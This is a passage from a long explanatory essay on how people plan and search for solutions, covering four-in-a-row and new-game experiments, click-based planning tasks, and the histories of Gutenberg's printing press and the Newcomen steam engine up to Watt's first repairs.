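Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions, each no more than two days after the last. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. According to the model, 36 points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer lapses of attention, while their heuristics got slightly worse, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. These figures add up to only 75, so the model leaves out some of what the players learned. Planning depth rose by about one move over the five sessions, although the players took slightly less time per move.

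The child with the logic puzzles relied less on trial and error as she practised, but these players searched more with practice. Better recognition may explain why. In a memory test, experienced players and novices saw boards for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. In one position, 16 of the 19 experienced players correctly replaced a line of three, compared with 8 of the 19 novices. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who take in such features more quickly can evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. Practice would then give players knowledge that helps them search further, much as Gobet proposed for chess.

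Volunteers in a laboratory may try harder than people playing for fun, so the researchers also studied Peak's phone version of the game. They analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users who had played at least 100 games. Between the first 20 games and games 81 to 100, ratings again rose by about 90 points and depth by nearly one move, and lapses became rarer. The phone players' heuristics also improved, but they started out worse than the laboratory players'. The laboratory players may already have had good heuristics, which would explain why theirs did not improve. The sample excludes people who stopped before 100 games, who may have learned less.

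Children seem to acquire good heuristics before they plan deeply. In *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues had 156 people aged 8 to 25 play the same game. Among 8- to 12-year-olds, the stronger players had better heuristics, and planning depth made no detectable difference. Among 18- to 25-year-olds, depth was the best predictor of strength, and heuristic quality no longer predicted it. The older players also took longer over their moves, so patience may explain part of their greater depth.

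One experiment casts doubt on how much looking further ahead helps. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. Estimated depth was about 0.6 of a move greater with the longest limit than with the shortest, as it should be if it measures how much people calculate, but they did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit. It is unclear why extra time would make people less attentive, and they used only a fraction of the time they had. The result also affects how to interpret the 36 points credited to planning, because that figure was calculated from the model, whereas getting people to look further ahead in the experiment did not improve their results.

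### Playing a game for the first time

All these players had some practice, so their skill could partly reflect earlier attempts. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied what people do before they have any practice. They made 121 games by varying the size and shape of the board, the number of pieces needed in a row, the number placed per turn and the way to win. In some games, a player who completes a line loses. More than 1,000 people took part, and nearly all the games were new to them.

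In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of some of these games and looked at an empty board. Without playing, they estimated how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. Together, the two answers give the first player's expected payoff, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. For example, someone who expects draws in 20% of games and first-player wins in 75% of the rest predicts a payoff of 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.4.

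Collins and colleagues suggest that people reach such estimates by imagining a few quick games. In their model, each imagined player scores every legal move by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, without considering the opponent's reply. The player then picks a move partly at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The model plays six games against itself and bases its estimate on the results. The table shows how closely the model's estimates matched people's average judgements, and how closely they matched when moves in the imagined games were chosen in other ways.

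| How the imagined players choose | Variance in people's judgements explained |
|---|---|
| Look one move ahead, with some randomness | 81% |
| Look about five moves ahead, with a more refined score | 65% |
| Use Monte Carlo tree search, a much heavier method that samples many continuations | 60% |
| Look one move ahead and always take the best-scoring move | 53% |
| Move at random | 47% |

The one-step model could hardly have done better, because when the researchers split the participants into two groups, one group's averages explained only 82% of the variance in the other's. But random play already explains nearly half of the variance, so a good part of people's judgements depends on features that matter however anyone plays, such as the size of the board. The deeper models probably did worse because they predict what would happen between strong players, which people with no experience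 of the game don't foresee.

The researchers set the number of games each person imagines at six, based on how much participants disagreed. If the first player wins 60% of the time, people's estimates of that share will vary widely if each person imagines one game, and very little if each imagines a hundred. With six games, the standard deviation of their estimates is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 6), or 20 percentage points. Participants' actual disagreement best matched five to seven imagined games. However, people may also disagree because they understood the rules differently or used the answer scale differently, which would make the model's estimate of the number of imagined games too low.

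Another 302 people played 40 of the games, along with tic-tac-toe, playing each only once. Over their 9,892 moves, the one-step model typically gave the chosen move about 1.7 times the probability that the deep-search model gave it. This was only about twice the probability given by random play, so much about people's choices remains unexplained. The one-step model was the best of the three in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, versions that looked further ahead did about as well as the one-step model, perhaps because having fewer empty squares makes it easier to think ahead.

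The one-step model still performs candidate search, because it compares moves before choosing one. It works like the driver who scored three roads at each junction, but within simulated games. Its search is very shallow and needs about 500 times fewer board evaluations than the deep model. Even so, on a five-by-five board, a simulated game of 15 moves requires scoring 25 + 24 + … + 11 = 270 positions, and six games require 1,620. A person could not consciously inspect that many in a minute or two. People may see at a glance which few squares matter, or imagine only parts of games. Collins and colleagues found that a version of the model that sometimes stops its simulated games early fits about as well. They also say that people may sometimes not simulate at all.

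These results help show where the trying took place, because no ancestor or teacher had worked out most of these games, and the players had no earlier attempts of their own to draw on. They could read a new goal and immediately judge moves by it, which they could not have done with a memorised answer. Familiar games did help them, though, since every game involved placing pieces on a grid and most rewarded making a line. Nobody knows whether people would look even one step ahead in a completely unfamiliar kind of game.

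People soon start looking further ahead. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes an experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues in which 32 students played 709 games of three kinds. Over about ten games, the students generally shifted from choosing the move with the biggest immediate gain towards choosing moves that took later turns into account, while self-improving AI agents made only brief and irregular progress. On the measure for each game, 29 of the 32 students improved.

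### Planning with a mouse

People's thoughts are harder to infer from their choices when there are few options and many ways to decide among them. In one task, a person guides a cartoon spider through a web for three moves, collecting gains and losses of 5 or 10 points. There are only eight routes, but a planner could consider the points in more than 2.7 billion sequences, so we can infer almost nothing about how someone chose a route from the route alone.

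Researchers hid the points in this task so that they could see how players planned. Players clicked on a place to reveal what it held, starting next to the spider and working outwards, and waited three seconds after each click. They could stop and move at any time. Each click stood for one step of thought, with the wait as a small deterrent. Among 95 players, 81.5% of clicks continued a route that looked best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. This resembles the best-first search in the four-in-a-row model, but here the researchers could observe the search directly.

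People also changed their method to suit the problem. When the large gains and losses were at the ends of the paths, they tended to follow one path to its end before trying another. When the large amounts were at the beginning, they compared the first steps of several paths. In a version that let them click anywhere, they often started at the far end and worked backwards if the largest amounts were there. A fixed habit of looking a few steps ahead would not produce all of these patterns.

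The method's obvious weakness is that players had to click to see the points, which pushed them to search, and everything they found stayed on the screen. The results are good evidence of how people search when they have to, but not of how often they search in their heads. In chess, the whole position is visible, and a player may recognise a good move without searching.

### Do people only act as if they search?

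Kuperwajs and colleagues treat several findings about human planning as well supported. People combine planning with habit, drop unpromising branches early and limit how far ahead they look. In four-in-a-row, they look further ahead as they gain experience. Chess players also seem to think longer when it is more useful. In 12.5 million online games, players spent more time on positions where deeper calculation would improve the move, and stronger players did this more. But Kuperwajs and colleagues stress that nobody can observe planning directly and that most of the evidence comes from fitting models to choices. They consider it an open question whether the findings extend beyond games such as chess and four-in-a-row.

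A model that searches may therefore predict the choices of people who don't. The standard laboratory test of planning shows how. Each of two buttons usually leads to its own room but sometimes to the other's, and the rooms contain prizes. Suppose the left button unexpectedly takes someone to the right-hand room, where they win. A person acting from habit presses left again, because left was followed by a prize. A planner presses right, because that button usually leads to the room where the prize was. People show a mixture of the two patterns. However, someone could learn the rule "after a prize in the right-hand room, press right" and act like a planner without looking ahead.

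A more powerful shortcut is the successor representation, a stored summary of what usually follows each action. If M(a, s) is how often someone expects to reach situation *s* after action *a*, and R(s) is what that situation is worth, the value of the action is

V(a) = Σ M(a, s) × R(s)

Suppose the driver heading for the coast remembers that the left turning usually leads past one toll booth and the right turning past four. If the goal changes from saving time to saving money, the driver can multiply the number of booths by the price of a toll and turn left, without imagining either route. The driver compares two options but does not look ahead step by step. A change of goal can reveal that someone is relying on a memorised route, but it would not reveal this method. A road closure might reveal it, because the stored numbers would then be out of date.

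Kris Jensen and colleagues at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, have proposed another alternative. In their theory, the brain combines a goal with its knowledge of what tends to follow what, and fills in the steps between, much as it fills in the hidden parts of an object. Someone with an important appointment might realise at once that lunch has to come first, without going through every action of the day. This would be general problem-solving with little or no search through candidates.

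Recordings of brain activity provide some evidence of real simulation. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells that normally signal its location fire in sequences that run ahead along the possible paths. In people, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe fast sequences with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step and is probably closer to what planning feels like. In five seconds, a player could imagine about six positions at the slow rate and between 25 and 125 at the fast rate. Researchers don't yet know whether the two processes play different roles in planning. Some simulation also happens after a reward or during rest, when there is no choice to make. It may be preparing later decisions, in which case the brain amortises some of its search by doing it in advance.

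In four-in-a-row, the as-if objection is weakest where the right move depends on a long forced sequence. Players with a few hours' practice have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so they are unlikely to have a stored answer for such a case, though a good eye for patterns might sometimes suggest the right move. First-time players have even less experience to draw on, but they also seem to look only one step ahead, and a quick impression of the board could imitate that more easily than it could a long calculation.

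## The printing press: a new combination of old crafts

The printing press was one of the LessWrong commenter's two examples of what people achieve by searching. Johannes Gutenberg of Mainz developed his press over perhaps fifteen years, and buyers could see sheets of his Bible in 1454. Someone playing four-in-a-row knows the rules and can test a move in a moment, but testing a recipe for type metal took a furnace, a mould and wages for a worker, and nobody in Europe in the 1430s could have stated the rules that determined whether it would work. Many of Gutenberg's techniques were much older than he was, though, so the strength of the commenter's example depends on how much his workshop had to find out for itself.

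### What a printer needed

To print with movable type, a printer sets a page from separate metal letters, inks them, presses paper against them, and later takes the page apart to reuse the letters. All the letters must be the same height, because a short one won't touch the paper. They need square sides so that they lock together in straight lines, but an *m* has to be wider than an *i*.

Several crafts already used similar techniques. Winemakers and papermakers used screw presses. Goldsmiths and coiners cut designs into steel punches and struck the punches into softer metal, and founders cast small metal badges in large numbers. Mills made paper, and European craftsmen printed pictures on it from carved woodblocks.

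None of these techniques would have worked for type without changes. The watery ink used on woodblocks gathers in drops on metal, so printers needed an oily ink, closer to the paints that artists mixed with linseed oil. A wine press still works if it squeezes unevenly, but a printing press must push a flat plate squarely onto thousands of small letters. Type metal has to melt easily and fill fine corners, but it also has to survive repeated pressing, and pure lead is too soft for that.

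The hardest problem was making enough matching letters. One page of the 42-line Bible has roughly 2,500 characters, and the workshop had several pages in progress at once. The University of Utah's *What is the earliest book printed from cast-metal moveable type?* describes the solution that historians traditionally credit to Gutenberg. A craftsman carves one letter on the end of a steel punch and strikes it into a piece of copper, leaving a hollow called a matrix. A founder fixes the matrix into the base of an adjustable hand mould and pours in a lead alloy. The founder then opens the mould, removes the letter and reuses the matrix. The careful work of carving one punch is therefore amortised over thousands of letters.

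### A secret in Strasbourg

The earliest evidence comes from a 1439 lawsuit in Strasbourg, where Gutenberg lived from 1434 to 1444. According to the Gutenberg-Gesellschaft's *Gutenberg in Strasbourg*, he and his partners planned to mass-produce small lead and tin mirrors for pilgrims to Aachen, who hoped the mirrors would catch the blessing of the relics. The partners expected the pilgrimage in 1439, but it took place in 1440, so they had to wait for their money. Meanwhile, Gutenberg promised in a second contract to teach his partners all his arts. When one of them, Andreas Dritzehn, died, his brothers sued for his investment or a place in the partnership.

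The witnesses mentioned a wooden press built by the turner Conrad Saspach, as well as lead and "moulds". The goldsmith Hans Dünne said he had earned more than 100 guilders by making things that belonged to "printing". After Dritzehn's death, Gutenberg had asked people to take apart a four-piece object so that nobody who saw it would understand its purpose. History of Information's *Gutenberg Begins Experimentation on Printing* reports that Theodore De Vinne, a nineteenth-century printer and historian, thought this object was a mould for casting type.

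De Vinne may have been right, but the partners also needed lead and moulds for their mirrors, and the German word for printing could mean pressing. The Morgan Library & Museum's *Who was Gutenberg?* calls the documents "not entirely clear". Hanebutt-Benz notes in *Gutenberg and Mainz* that nobody has found a book printed in Strasbourg before 1460. The Gutenberg-Gesellschaft concludes that Gutenberg was still experimenting there. If so, about fourteen years passed between the secret project of 1438 and the start of work on the Bible. Nobody knows where he was or what he was doing from 1444 to 1448.

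The mirrors may still have mattered to printing. To make them, the partners had to cast large numbers of small, detailed objects in a soft alloy, and making type mostly involves the same work. Gutenberg's associates also included a goldsmith and a turner, who could bring methods their trades had developed long before. But generations of badge-makers had improved the casting technique without realising that it could also produce letters, so someone still had to make that connection.

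### Fust's money

Gutenberg was back in Mainz by October 1448, when he borrowed 150 guilders. The merchant Johann Fust lent him 800 more in 1449 or 1450 to make equipment, which served as security for the loan. In 1452 or 1453 Fust paid another 800 for the "work of the books", the term used in the documents. A town house in Mainz cost about 500 guilders, according to the Gutenberg-Gesellschaft's *Gutenberg´s invention*, so Fust's 1,600 guilders could have bought about three.

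By 1455 Fust wanted his money back, and on 6 November the notary Ulrich Helmasperger recorded a hearing in the dispute. History of Information gives Fust's claim as 2,026 guilders with interest. According to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *November 6*, Gutenberg replied that Fust had not expected interest and that part of the money was for supplies and wages. The notary's record does not describe a press or a type mould. Historians connect the record with the Bible because of the dates, the sums and the phrase about books.

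Fust's loans show how expensive the project was, but not how many experiments they funded. A good part of the second 800 guilders must have gone on wages and materials, since the workshop printed about 180 Bibles, some 30 of them on parchment. The first loan is a better guide to the cost of the equipment, but Gutenberg would have needed that money even if he had already settled on a design.

Hanebutt-Benz estimates that work on the Bible began three and a half years after the loan of 1448, following a long period of testing. She thinks the workshop first printed Latin school grammars, which were short and certain to sell. Such jobs would have let the printers test their methods cheaply and earn some money. But few of the surviving pieces can be dated so early. Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz* dates its earliest grammar to about 1453 or 1454, and an indulgence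 (a form the Church sold to believers) to 1454. A fragment of a German poem about the Last Judgment may come from before 1450, but according to *Gutenberg and his time in data*, historians have not settled when or where Gutenberg printed it.

The Bible itself shows that the workshop tried some ways of working and then replaced them. The first pages have 40 lines to a column, and then the printers fitted in 41 and finally 42, which saved paper. They also began by printing headings in red, but soon left them for scribes to add by hand. By then, however, the workshop already had a working press, ink and type, so we can learn little from these changes about how it found them.

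### Did Gutenberg have a reusable mould?

In 2001 Paul Needham, a librarian at Princeton, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a physics graduate, questioned whether Gutenberg's first types came from reusable matrices. They photographed a papal letter Gutenberg printed in 1456 and used software to compare many examples of the same character, such as the lower-case *i*. Characters from a single matrix should differ only because of ink, wear or damage. History of Information's *Computational Analytical Bibliography Makes Typographical Discovery* explains that the differences seemed too large for this, even in a shape as simple as a hyphen.

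Needham and Agüera y Arcas concluded that the workshop had made each piece of type individually. According to Princeton University, they suggested that Gutenberg cast letters in sand moulds that he had to break to get the letters out. They also saw signs that the letters were made up of separate strokes. A founder might have pressed a few simple shapes into the sand in different combinations, much as Mesopotamian scribes built up signs from wedge-shaped marks in clay.

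If they are right, someone could have printed the first books without thinking of the whole system. Movable type would have worked with temporary moulds, and the reusable matrix would have come later, perhaps from another printer. The invention would look more like gradual improvement in a craft. Someone would still have had to see that type was worth the labour of making it this way.

Other specialists were not convinced. Some quoted in PrintWeek's *Gutenberg put in doubt again via BBC2 show* thought the irregularities might come from the age of the books. Reske (2021), in *Did Johannes Gutenberg invent the hand mould?*, made a more serious objection. He found that the manufacture of the type and the inking affected the printed shapes so much that software was unsuitable for comparing them, so he judged the similarities by eye, using a microscope and image-editing software.

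Reske first examined later fifteenth-century books whose printers had definitely used hand mould type, then a copy of the papal letter and the fragment of the poem. The letters in the later books were no more alike than those in the early works, so this kind of variation can't show that Gutenberg lacked a hand mould. This is a strong reply to the main argument, but it depends on one scholar's visual judgement, and early type that fits the traditional method might also fit another.

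Some of the variation could have arisen even if Gutenberg's founders used permanent matrices, because they may have had more than one for each letter. *Classifying the typefaces of the Gutenberg 42-line bible* (2010) used statistics to group examples of *i* and *a* from a single page of the Bible by shape, and concluded that each letter came from several matrices. But the Bible's type is different from the type in the papal letter, so this result can't settle how the workshop made the earlier type.

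No mould from Gutenberg's workshop survives. CircuitousRoot's *The Typefounder's Hand Mold* says that nothing certain is known about hand moulds in the first fifty years of typefounding. Researchers are still proposing and testing methods. Archetype Publications' *From Jikji to Gutenberg*, a collection from a project begun in 2020, includes a chapter by Jonathan Thornton on how early Western founders might have cast type, with supporting experiments. Such experiments can show that a method was possible, but several methods may have been.

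### Earlier type in China and Korea

Bi Sheng, a Chinese commoner, printed from movable type in the 1040s, long before Gutenberg. He carved characters in clay and baked them, then set them on an iron plate coated with resin, wax and paper ash. He warmed the plate to fix the characters in place and again to release them. The scholar Shen Kuo, who described the method later that century, wrote that Bi Sheng did not use wood because its grain was uneven, it swelled when damp, and it stuck to the resin.

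Shen Kuo gives reasons why Bi Sheng chose clay over wood, which is more than anyone recorded about Gutenberg's choices. But the reasons may be Shen Kuo's own, and he doesn't say whether Bi Sheng tried wood or only thought about it. Later Chinese printers made wooden type work, while clay type remained rare.

The oldest surviving book that historians generally accept as printed from metal type is the *Jikji*, a collection of Buddhist teachings that monks in Cheongju, Korea, printed in 1377. Korean printers had already used metal type in 1239 for a commentary on a Buddhist poem. According to the University of Utah, that work survives only in a later woodblock edition. But Yoo and Yun, in *Discovery of the new world's oldest extant metal-type-printed book*, compared two nearly identical copies and concluded that one of them is the metal-type printing of 1239. That would make it 216 years older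 than Gutenberg's Bible.

Korean printers also improved their methods within a few years. According to the royal annals, workers at the state printing office once held their type in place with melted wax and could print only a few sheets a day. An entry from 1421 records that King Sejong had ordered officials to recast the type and plates so that they fitted exactly. The type then stayed in place without wax, and the workers could print far more. Court writers had good reason to credit the king, but someone had clearly identified what was slowing the work and changed the equipment to fix it, without needing generations of copying.

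No one has found evidence that Gutenberg knew about any of this. Uwe Bergmann, a physicist who studies early printing with X-rays, called it "the million-dollar question" in Physics Magazine, and according to the article a definite answer is unlikely. His colleague Minhal Gardezi said in Inverse's *X-rays could reveal the secrets hidden in Gutenberg's first Bibles* that some Western and Korean documents contained "totally different types of metal". This doesn't rule out contact, since a traveller could have passed on the idea of movable type without a recipe for the metal. Even if Gutenberg cast type in sand, as Korean founders did, that wouldn't prove contact, because European founders already used sand to cast other metal objects.

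Even a rumour of Korean printing could have helped Gutenberg, because people can search with more confidence when they know a problem has a solution. But he would still have had most of the work to do. Korean printers laid the paper on the inked type and rubbed it by hand instead of using a screw press, and their ink was made for rubbing.

Gutenberg may also have had rivals in Europe. In 1444 Procopius Waldvogel, a goldsmith from Prague, was teaching people in Avignon a method of "artificial writing" that used steel alphabets and metal forms. Rosenfeld, Kassel and Naimy (2023) connect him with their argument that someone in Europe printed before Gutenberg, in *Gutenberg Did Not Print the First Book In Europe*. No known book is certainly Waldvogel's work. If he was trying to print, at least two people with access to goldsmiths' skills were working on the problem at about the same time, and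 Gutenberg's success depended less on one unusual mind.

### Inherited, tried out or improved later

For each part of the process, the table shows what came from older crafts and what someone still had to work out in Strasbourg or Mainz.

| Part | Already in use | Left to work out | After the first Bible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Screw presses for wine and paper | Even pressure on a flat page | Printers kept the basic design |
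| Type | Steel punches, casting of small objects | Many letters of equal height, by a disputed method | Founders used hand moulds, and engravers cut finer punches |
| Type metal | Alloys of lead and tin | A mixture both easy to cast and hard enough to print with | Founders continued to vary the mixture |
| Ink | Woodblock ink, painters' oils | An oily ink that coats metal evenly | Printers made their own versions |
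| Paper | A regular supply from mills | How to prepare it for metal type | Little change in kind |

Paper was the most clearly inherited part. The press and the ink were adaptations, and type required the most new work, whichever casting method the workshop used. Later printers mostly copied existing methods. According to De Vinne's history, nearly all the people who brought printing to southern Europe had German names and used Gutenberg's tools and methods. Bridwell Library's *Beginnings in Mainz* reports that presses had operated in more than 240 European towns by 1500. Most of the printers in those towns didn't need to search for a way to print because someone could teach them.

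Some printers did improve on what they had learned. Nicolas Jenson, who had been an engraver at the mint in Tours, cut better punches in Venice than the printers before him. His advantage came from an older craft, as much of Gutenberg's had.

Old crafts also make the search much smaller. Suppose printing has five parts and a workshop knows four versions of each, only one of which will do. Testing complete combinations could take up to 4⁵, or 1,024, tests, but if the workshop can test each part separately, it needs at most 20. A goldsmith who already knows which metals cast well can skip some of those. In practice the parts depend on one another, because an ink that suits one metal may smear on the wrong paper, so the number of tests would lie somewhere between 20 and 1,024, though nobody knows what it was for Gutenberg.

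If printing had come from copying and small variations alone, there should have been a long line of workshops with slightly better methods, each useful enough to survive. Historians have found such a line for presses, punches and casting, but not for their combination in Europe. Gutenberg and his associates developed that combination in perhaps fifteen years. They also borrowed money for it before they had anything to sell. Fust paid for equipment to make a product he could not yet buy anywhere, so Gutenberg must have been able to describe the goal and persuade him that it could be reached.

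This is good evidence of general problem-solving but weaker evidence of candidate search in the narrow sense. Gutenberg may have compared several moulds in his head before making one, or made a poor mould and kept correcting it until the letters fitted. Saspach or Dünne may have solved some of the problems without him. Any of these would fit the loans and the witnesses' statements.

The failures would help decide between them, but founders melt down bad type and reuse the metal. A workshop that wanted to keep its method secret also had good reason not to record its failures. The steam engine is a better case for counting attempts, because its inventors left patents, letters and measurements.

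## The steam engine: accident, measurement and shared improvement

The first steam engines pumped water out of mines. Miners who dug below the level where water drains away by itself had to lift it with horses or waterwheels, and the cost ruined some mine owners. The earliest inventors of steam engines left almost as few records of their failures as Gutenberg did. But from about 1770, engineers measured how much water an engine could lift with a given amount of coal, so we can compare what they gained from testing, theory and copying.

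### Letting the air do the pushing

Steam at ordinary air pressure takes up about 1,700 times as much room as the water it came from. If a closed vessel full of steam cools, the steam condenses into a little water and leaves the vessel almost empty. The air outside then presses on the vessel with up to 14.7 pounds per square inch. Denis Papin, a French scientist, showed that this pressure could do work. He boiled water in a cylinder to raise a piston, and when the steam condensed, the piston came down with enough force to lift a heavy weight. According to *Newcomen Engine* in Grace's Guide, he never turned this into a practical machine.

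In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump with no piston. Steam filled a vessel, cold water poured over the outside condensed it, and air pressure pushed water up a pipe from the mine into the vessel. Air pressure can't push water higher than about 34 feet, and Savery's pump managed about 30. To lift the water further, he used pressurized steam to drive it out of the vessel, but the joints couldn't withstand the pressure. *July 2, 1698* (2018), an American Physical Society article, explains that the engines were prone to exploding and used too much fuel to be economical in mines.

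Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, and his assistant John Calley, a plumber, solved both problems. They hung a piston from one end of a large rocking beam and the mine's pump rods from the other. The rods were heavier, so they pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder beneath it. A valve then shut off the supply, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder. The air pushed the piston down, which raised the rods and a load of water. When fresh steam entered, the rods sank and the cycle began again. The steam pressure never needed to be much above that of the air, so it was unlikely to burst anything, and a wider cylinder could lift water from a greater depth.

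Their first well-documented engine started work near Dudley Castle in Staffordshire in 1712. Its cylinder was 21 inches wide. The engine made 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 gallons of water from a depth of 153 feet, which is about five and a half horsepower.

Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who knew both inventors, wrote in 1734 that Newcomen had worked on the engine for ten years. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* gives about fourteen years. Nobody knows how many versions the inventors tried. Grace's Guide reports that they probably put an engine in a Cornish mine before 1712, and that its cylinder may have gone to a coalworks near Dudley in 1710, so the famous engine may not have been their first full-size one.

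### The story of the leak

The jet of cold water inside the cylinder made the engine practical, because cooling the cylinder from outside took too long. Two early writers reported that the inventors discovered this method by accident. According to Triewald's *Short Description of the Fire- and Air-Machine at the Dannemora Mines*, the inventors were testing a model with cold water in a lead case around the cylinder. The steam melted some solder that covered a flaw in the metal, and cold water rushed in. It condensed the steam so suddenly that the piston broke its chain and smashed the bottom of the cylinder and the lid of the boiler.

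John Theophilus Desaguliers, an English lecturer on science, told a different story in 1744. The inventors were surprised to see the engine make several quick strokes, and when they looked for the cause, they found a hole in the piston. Newcomen kept a layer of water on top of the piston to seal it, and some of it had leaked through the hole.

Neither man witnessed the accident. Triewald lived in England from 1716, at least four years after it, and Desaguliers published more than thirty years after it. Both also had a low opinion of the inventors' learning. Triewald saw the accident as an act of providence on behalf of "ignorant folk". The historian L. T. C. Rolt, quoted by Grace's Guide, placed Desaguliers among those who thought untrained men could succeed only by luck. Desaguliers made mistakes about other parts of the engine too.

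Triewald's version is also physically doubtful, because ordinary solder of tin and lead melts at 183 °C or above, and steam at Newcomen's pressure is barely hotter than 100 °C. *A descriptive and historical account of hydraulic and other machines* records that Savery's high-pressure steam did melt joints, so Triewald may have confused the two engines, or the patch may have come loose without melting. A leak through the piston is easier to believe because it needs no melted metal. The accounts agree that cold water got in by mistake, which is probably true, though both men may have heard versions of a single story.

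Even if the story is true, the accident helped Newcomen and Calley only because they were ready for it. They already had a piston, a boiler and a load to lift, and they knew that cold water condenses steam. They still had to find the leak, see why it made the engine faster, and build a valve to let in the right amount of water at the right moment on every stroke. The accident gave them one good candidate they had not thought of, but they had to evaluate it themselves.

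### What Newcomen knew

The historian H. Floris Cohen thinks that no craftsman could have reached this design without new science. In *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition* (2009), he argues that the engine depends on the idea that people can create a vacuum and that the air will then press on it, which was foreign to common sense and unknown before the seventeenth century. Evangelista Torricelli had argued in the 1640s that air has weight, and Otto von Guericke later used air pressure on a piston to lift more than a ton. Cohen accepts that turning the idea into a working engine took trial and error. On this view, inventors knew from theory which kind of machine to look for and used craft to find one that worked.

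Anton Howes used to tell much the same story but now has doubts. His *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?* describes a fountain that the French engineer Salomon de Caus published in 1615. The sun heated copper vessels and drove water out of them, and when the vessels cooled at night, they drew up more water from a cistern. De Caus believed that nature abhors a vacuum and pulls the water up to prevent one. His theory was wrong, but it led him to a device that worked much like Savery's. He couldn't have learned from it that the water would stop rising at 34 feet, which matters a good deal in a mine.

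It is also unclear which earlier work Newcomen knew about. Triewald claimed that Newcomen knew nothing of Savery's work. But Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, quotes an account according to which Savery's projects in Cornwall made his engine well known to local engineers, including Newcomen, and according to APS, Savery hired Newcomen to forge parts. Howes finds it plausible that Newcomen had read Papin, but there is no proof.

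Newcomen's method of calculating an engine's power is better evidence. Rolt and Allen (1977) reprint it from Desaguliers in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen*. Newcomen squared the cylinder's diameter in inches and dropped the last digit. The remaining number was the force in hundredweights of 112 pounds, and the dropped digit times ten gave the additional pounds. For the Dudley engine, 21² is 441, which gives 44 hundredweight and 10 pounds, or 4,938 pounds. Over the piston's 346 square inches, that is 14.3 pounds per square inch, close to atmospheric pressure. He then subtracted a quarter to a third for friction and other losses.

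Triewald wrote that the inventors always attributed the engine's power to the steam, and that Isaac Newton had complained about this. Someone who used this rule was at least working with the right number, wherever he got it. But Newcomen may have learned the rule from others after 1712, so it doesn't prove that he began with the theory.

A boiler's steam output depends mainly on how much of its surface the fire heats, but the inventors thought it was proportional to the amount of water inside, so they made their boilers tall. When a colliery owner in Newcastle asked for a 33-inch cylinder, they refused because they believed no boiler could supply it. Triewald offered to build it himself. He was vain and liked to show that he knew better, but Rolt and Allen think he was right on this point, since a 1719 engraving of the Dudley engine shows a tall boiler.

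### Improvements by builders and attendants

By 1733, when the patent that covered Newcomen's engines expired, builders had put up about 110 of them. They copied the general design and changed details that gave trouble. For example, early engines gradually lost power and stopped because air came in with the steam and collected in the cylinder, so Newcomen added a valve to let it out. Boilers also gave trouble, and one engine near Leeds burned out four of them in four years.

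According to legend, the best-known improvement came from a boy called Humphrey Potter, who had to open and close the valves by hand and tied them to the beam with string so that he could go and play. Rolt and Allen think that the engines already worked by themselves but had to wait between strokes, because the first boilers were so weak that each stroke used up their steam. A float inside the boiler kept the cold-water valve shut until the pressure had recovered. With better boilers, the float delayed the engine unnecessarily. Potter's cord opened the valve directly and raised the speed from 6–10 strokes a minute to 15 or 16. Rolt and Allen admit that this reconstruction is partly guesswork.

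The faster engines had less time to cool, so their vacuum was weaker. Builders reduced the load from about 9½ pounds per square inch of piston to 7, and found that the engines pumped more water per hour.

### Smeaton's tests

The engineer John Smeaton measured how engines performed instead of relying on scattered experience. He compared them by their *duty*, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. On Tyneside he found that an engine with a 60-inch cylinder was about three horsepower more powerful than one with a 75-inch cylinder. Some pistons were loose and others too tight, some fires were too far below their boilers, and some pistons had too much water on top, which cooled them. The best engine he found had a duty of 7.44 million.

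He also built a small model engine and varied one part at a time, so that if the duty rose, he knew which change had caused it. A builder who copies a good engine cannot tell which features make it good, and may copy its faults too. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes this work as systematic trial and error, but neither he nor the Hopkin Thomas Project gives the number of trials. Smeaton's 52-inch engine at Long Benton in 1772 had a duty of 9.45 million, 27% more than the best he had found. Nuvolari writes that this almost doubled earlier results, which can only be true in comparison with ordinary engines.

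Varying one part at a time can miss an improvement that requires two changes at once, as the change in speed after Potter's cord shows. The water an engine lifts per minute depends on its load multiplied by its speed. The product is 76 at 9½ pounds and eight strokes a minute, and rises by more than a third, to 105, at 7 pounds and 15 strokes. But an experimenter who reduced only the load would get 56 and restore the original load. One who raised only the speed would find that the weaker vacuum could no longer lift the heavy load.

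Smeaton's method was also limited to the parts the engine already had. He bored cylinders more accurately, put wood under the piston so that it absorbed less heat, and adjusted the amount of cold water. He had no theory of heat from which to work out how much steam was wasted, and every engine he tested condensed its steam inside the cylinder. A bushel of good coal releases enough heat to do roughly 850 million foot-pounds of work, and his best engine at Long Benton still wasted about 99% of that energy.

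### Watt measures the steam

James Watt made scientific instruments for the University of Glasgow. In the winter of 1763–64 he repaired the university's model of a Newcomen engine and was surprised that it made only a few strokes before its boiler ran out of steam. He described what he did next in an account he wrote about fifty years later.

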